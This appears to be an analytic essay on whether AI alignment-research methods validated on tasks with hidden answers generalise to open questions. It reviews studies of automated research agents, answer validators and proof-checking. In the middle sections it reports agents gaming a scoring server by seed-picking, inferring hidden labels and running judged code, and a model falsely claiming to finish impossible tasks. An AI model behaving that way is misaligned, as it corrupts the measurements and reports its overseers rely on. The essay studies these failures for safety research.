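Almost all the evidence for the six methods comes from surrogate tasks, where somebody knew the answer and hid it from the model and the judge. Optimists think this hardly matters, because a method that doesn't use the answers works the same way whether or not anybody has them. If it recovers hidden answers, they argue, it should also find unknown ones.

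Sceptics argue that questions with known answers are an unusually easy sample. People have already answered them, and models' training data often includes what those people wrote. Researchers can also compare a method's results with the answers and adjust the method until it works, which a developer with an open research question can't do.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different vague suggestion about where to begin. The agents could devise methods, write code, train models and read one another's findings. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and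 the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had no access to the gold labels, but they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked to a separate server, which scored each set against those labels. So the search for a method relied on gold labels throughout, even if the finished method needed none.

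The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. Some trained the same method repeatedly with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels from how their scores changed between submissions. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted any of this. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating, but only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

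On maths and coding, methods that exploited such patterns also did well on harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside for testing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on surrogate tasks, because a shortcut such as choosing the most common answer can carry over from one set of known answers to another and still be useless on an open question.

The researchers tested whether the agents' honest methods carried over by applying two of the best from the chatbot task to maths and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths. In coding it recovered 0.47, about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The second method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker in coding.

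The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the method Wen and colleagues name had scored only 0.78 on the original task. They suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's opinions was too crude, and they tested only one idea. Even so, much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers moved a method between tasks or models whose results they could check. I see no reason to expect a smaller loss on tasks whose results they can't check.

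### From a hard exam to unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested judges on questions with no known answer. They began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had attracted many views and votes but no answers. Language models then removed questions that were vague, subjective or apparently too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Most are about science or mathematics, but some are about other things, such as identifying a science-fiction book from part of its plot.

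Nie and colleagues call their judges validators, because their job is to reject wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. They compared designs on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers, which they withheld from the validators. The main design used OpenAI's o3 model and had three stages:

1. Infer the question from the answer, and compare it with the real question.
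2. Check the answer for errors of fact and logic.
3. Judge whether the answer is correct and complete.

The validator repeated each check three times, and an answer had to pass every time.

About 13% of the exam answers were right. Among those that the o3 validator approved, 31% were right. The best design, which also required approval from Google's Gemini, raised this to 40%. This design's verdicts were right 85% of the time, slightly less than the 87% that a validator would have achieved by rejecting every answer.

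Eight models then tried the unsolved questions, and the o3 validator approved at least one answer to 144 of the 500. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10, or 11%. Wrong answers were probably overrepresented among those checked, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But the overall figure would reach 31% only if about two thirds of the 53 unchecked questions had a right answer. A common fault was citing references that didn't exist, which the validator missed because it couldn't search the web.

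The share of approved answers that are right can fall even if the validator is just as good at telling right from wrong. On the exam, where 13% of the answers were right, the o3 validator approved about 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, so about 31% of its approvals were correct. If only 4% of the answers had been right, the same validator would have been correct in 11% of its approvals. This isn't the full explanation, since the validator approved only about 5% of the answers to the unsolved questions, fewer than those rates imply. But a developer still can't assume that 31% of approvals will be correct on new questions, because she would need to know how many of the new answers were right, which is what she wanted the validator to help her find out.

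The project's website was supposed to collect further answers and expert reviews. On UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page, OpenAI's GPT-5 has the highest approval rate, with 88 of its 500 answers approved. Experts have confirmed none of them, though that may only be because nobody has checked. The total number of solved questions is still ten, and the only news item dates from August 2025.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

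Bowkis and colleagues argue that results will carry over least well to the tasks where they matter most. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more AI safety research, and people use that research to estimate whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Some of this research is fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge it.

Their first concern is that training may remove obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 of each, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If training removes all the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, reviewers will find only five. The reports will seem to have a tenth as many mistakes as before, although half of the original mistakes remain.

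Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. People may also review the agents' work too quickly because there is so much of it.

Their second concern is that the evidence may be correlated. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a model is dangerous, and each has a 50% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss is about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and none of them would work if it were wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss is about 10%, even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Agents with the same training are likely to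 share such assumptions, and so are the people who review them.

The evidence for the six methods also depends on a single assumption, that surrogate tasks are like open questions. Ten successes on surrogate tasks are therefore not ten independent reasons to trust a method on open questions.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this, because the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous model. They see two ways to train agents for these tasks, each with an unsolved problem.

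One approach, generalisation, is to train an agent on a related task that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But this training can be no better than those tests. To find out whether the skill had carried over, she would also have to grade the experiments the agent designed, which is the task she couldn't supervise. She would need either a theory that reliably predicts how skills carry over or a better way to grade the experiments.

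The second is scalable oversight, in which people judge small parts of a task instead of the whole, as they do in debate. Some of the parts will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. People also have to combine the parts. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, rather than steps in a deduction as in the original form of debate. Bowkis and colleagues know of no protocol that combines such probabilities satisfactorily.

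Models already write well, although nobody can say exactly what makes writing good. Bowkis and colleagues explain that people can recognise good writing when they read it, so they can train a model on their judgements. That seems right to me, and it means this success may not carry over to tasks where people can't recognise a good answer. There is less direct evidence for their broader argument, because the failures they cite are ones that somebody caught, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of attempts that it had finished an impossible coding task. Nobody knows how many mistakes reviewers miss on the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

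### Automating what people can measure

A developer could avoid part of this problem by giving agents only tasks she can measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce it.

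The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests at once. For each test, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, and then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of two tests would score 0.40, but one that closed 80% on the first and nothing on the second would score 0. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

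For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better when another AI system tried to provoke the fault in conversation. When the agents had only one test, the improvement did not carry over. A varied set of tests may therefore be one of the best protections against results that hold only on a surrogate task.

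The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts and probably benefited from luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, fewer than the earlier experiment might have suggested. Most of these cases involved agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score.

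In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had undergone Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably slightly inflated, because the agent used that same audit to choose data. The result is still much better than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that this agent could measure its progress on the large model itself, instead of reusing a method that had worked on a small one.

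This is a strong case for automating work on faults that people can already measure. It is consistent with the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing measurable faults. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that agents can't work on a fault nobody has written a test for. People still have to decide what to test, and models have done little better than chance on TASTE, which measures a similar kind of judgement.

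### Recording verdicts before the answers arrive

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to use the same method on questions with hidden answers and on open questions, record all its verdicts, and score those on the open questions once the answers were known. They could compare judges, votes, debates and the neighbouring problems that Son and colleagues used. The test might not need to be large, because with about 31 approved answers from each group, a difference as big as the one between 31% and 11% would equal two standard errors.

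Mathematics is a good place to start because AI systems now settle some open problems within weeks and a computer can check the proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model made the list on 12 August 2026 and worked on the conjectures until 1 September. The researchers then removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87.

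| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems, because a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A developer who used the model's confidence as a reward would need to know that its ranking was informative but its probabilities were far too high. But these were forecasts of the model's own success, which are easier to score than verdicts on whether someone else's argument is sound.

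Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts of that second kind in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They took 200 random conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and GPT models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new copy of the same model approved 84% of these, or about 105. No expert has checked them, but the approvals can be scored as mathematicians settle the conjectures. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as settling a conjecture, because some of the counterexamples exploit careless wording. One uses a graph with a single point, which whoever posed the conjecture probably never meant to include.

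A few problems solved this year show that the most informative test questions would be those whose answers experts did not expect. An AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so verdicts recorded beforehand would have helped to distinguish judges that could assess the mathematics from judges that repeated expert opinion. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, moved four that were resolved in 2026 into a separate set for testing whether models can rediscover the solutions. Anyone who had recorded a judge's verdicts on those four could now score them. One of the four, whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational, would have been a poor test, because most mathematicians already expected it to be.

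Mathematicians have also run a version of the test in which the wait is short. For *First Proof* (2026), they posted encrypted answers to ten research questions they had solved but not published, then released the answers after AI systems had tried the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least two of the problems had been open for years, and that proofs are hard to check without expert review. In a later round, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares model judges with these referees. Its method found 66% of the errors the referees had found, while a simpler judge found 54%. About three quarters of the errors each judge reported were real. The comparison left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, so it provides little evidence about the difficult cases. The test is also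 still a surrogate, because somebody had already solved every problem.

Researchers who tried this with open questions would need to check that nobody had already answered them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes a search through 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. The search produced answers to 13, but eight of those were already in the literature. Researchers would also need to prove that nobody had altered the verdicts later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) does this for predictions about science by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, which an edited file would no longer match. Some of those predictions will not be scored until 2029.

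The researchers should also set a deadline and report how many questions were still open when it passed. Nie and colleagues found that people can often refute a bad answer sooner than they can confirm a good one, so an early count would make every method look worse than it is. For some tasks, such as a laboratory's choice between two research projects, waiting won't help.
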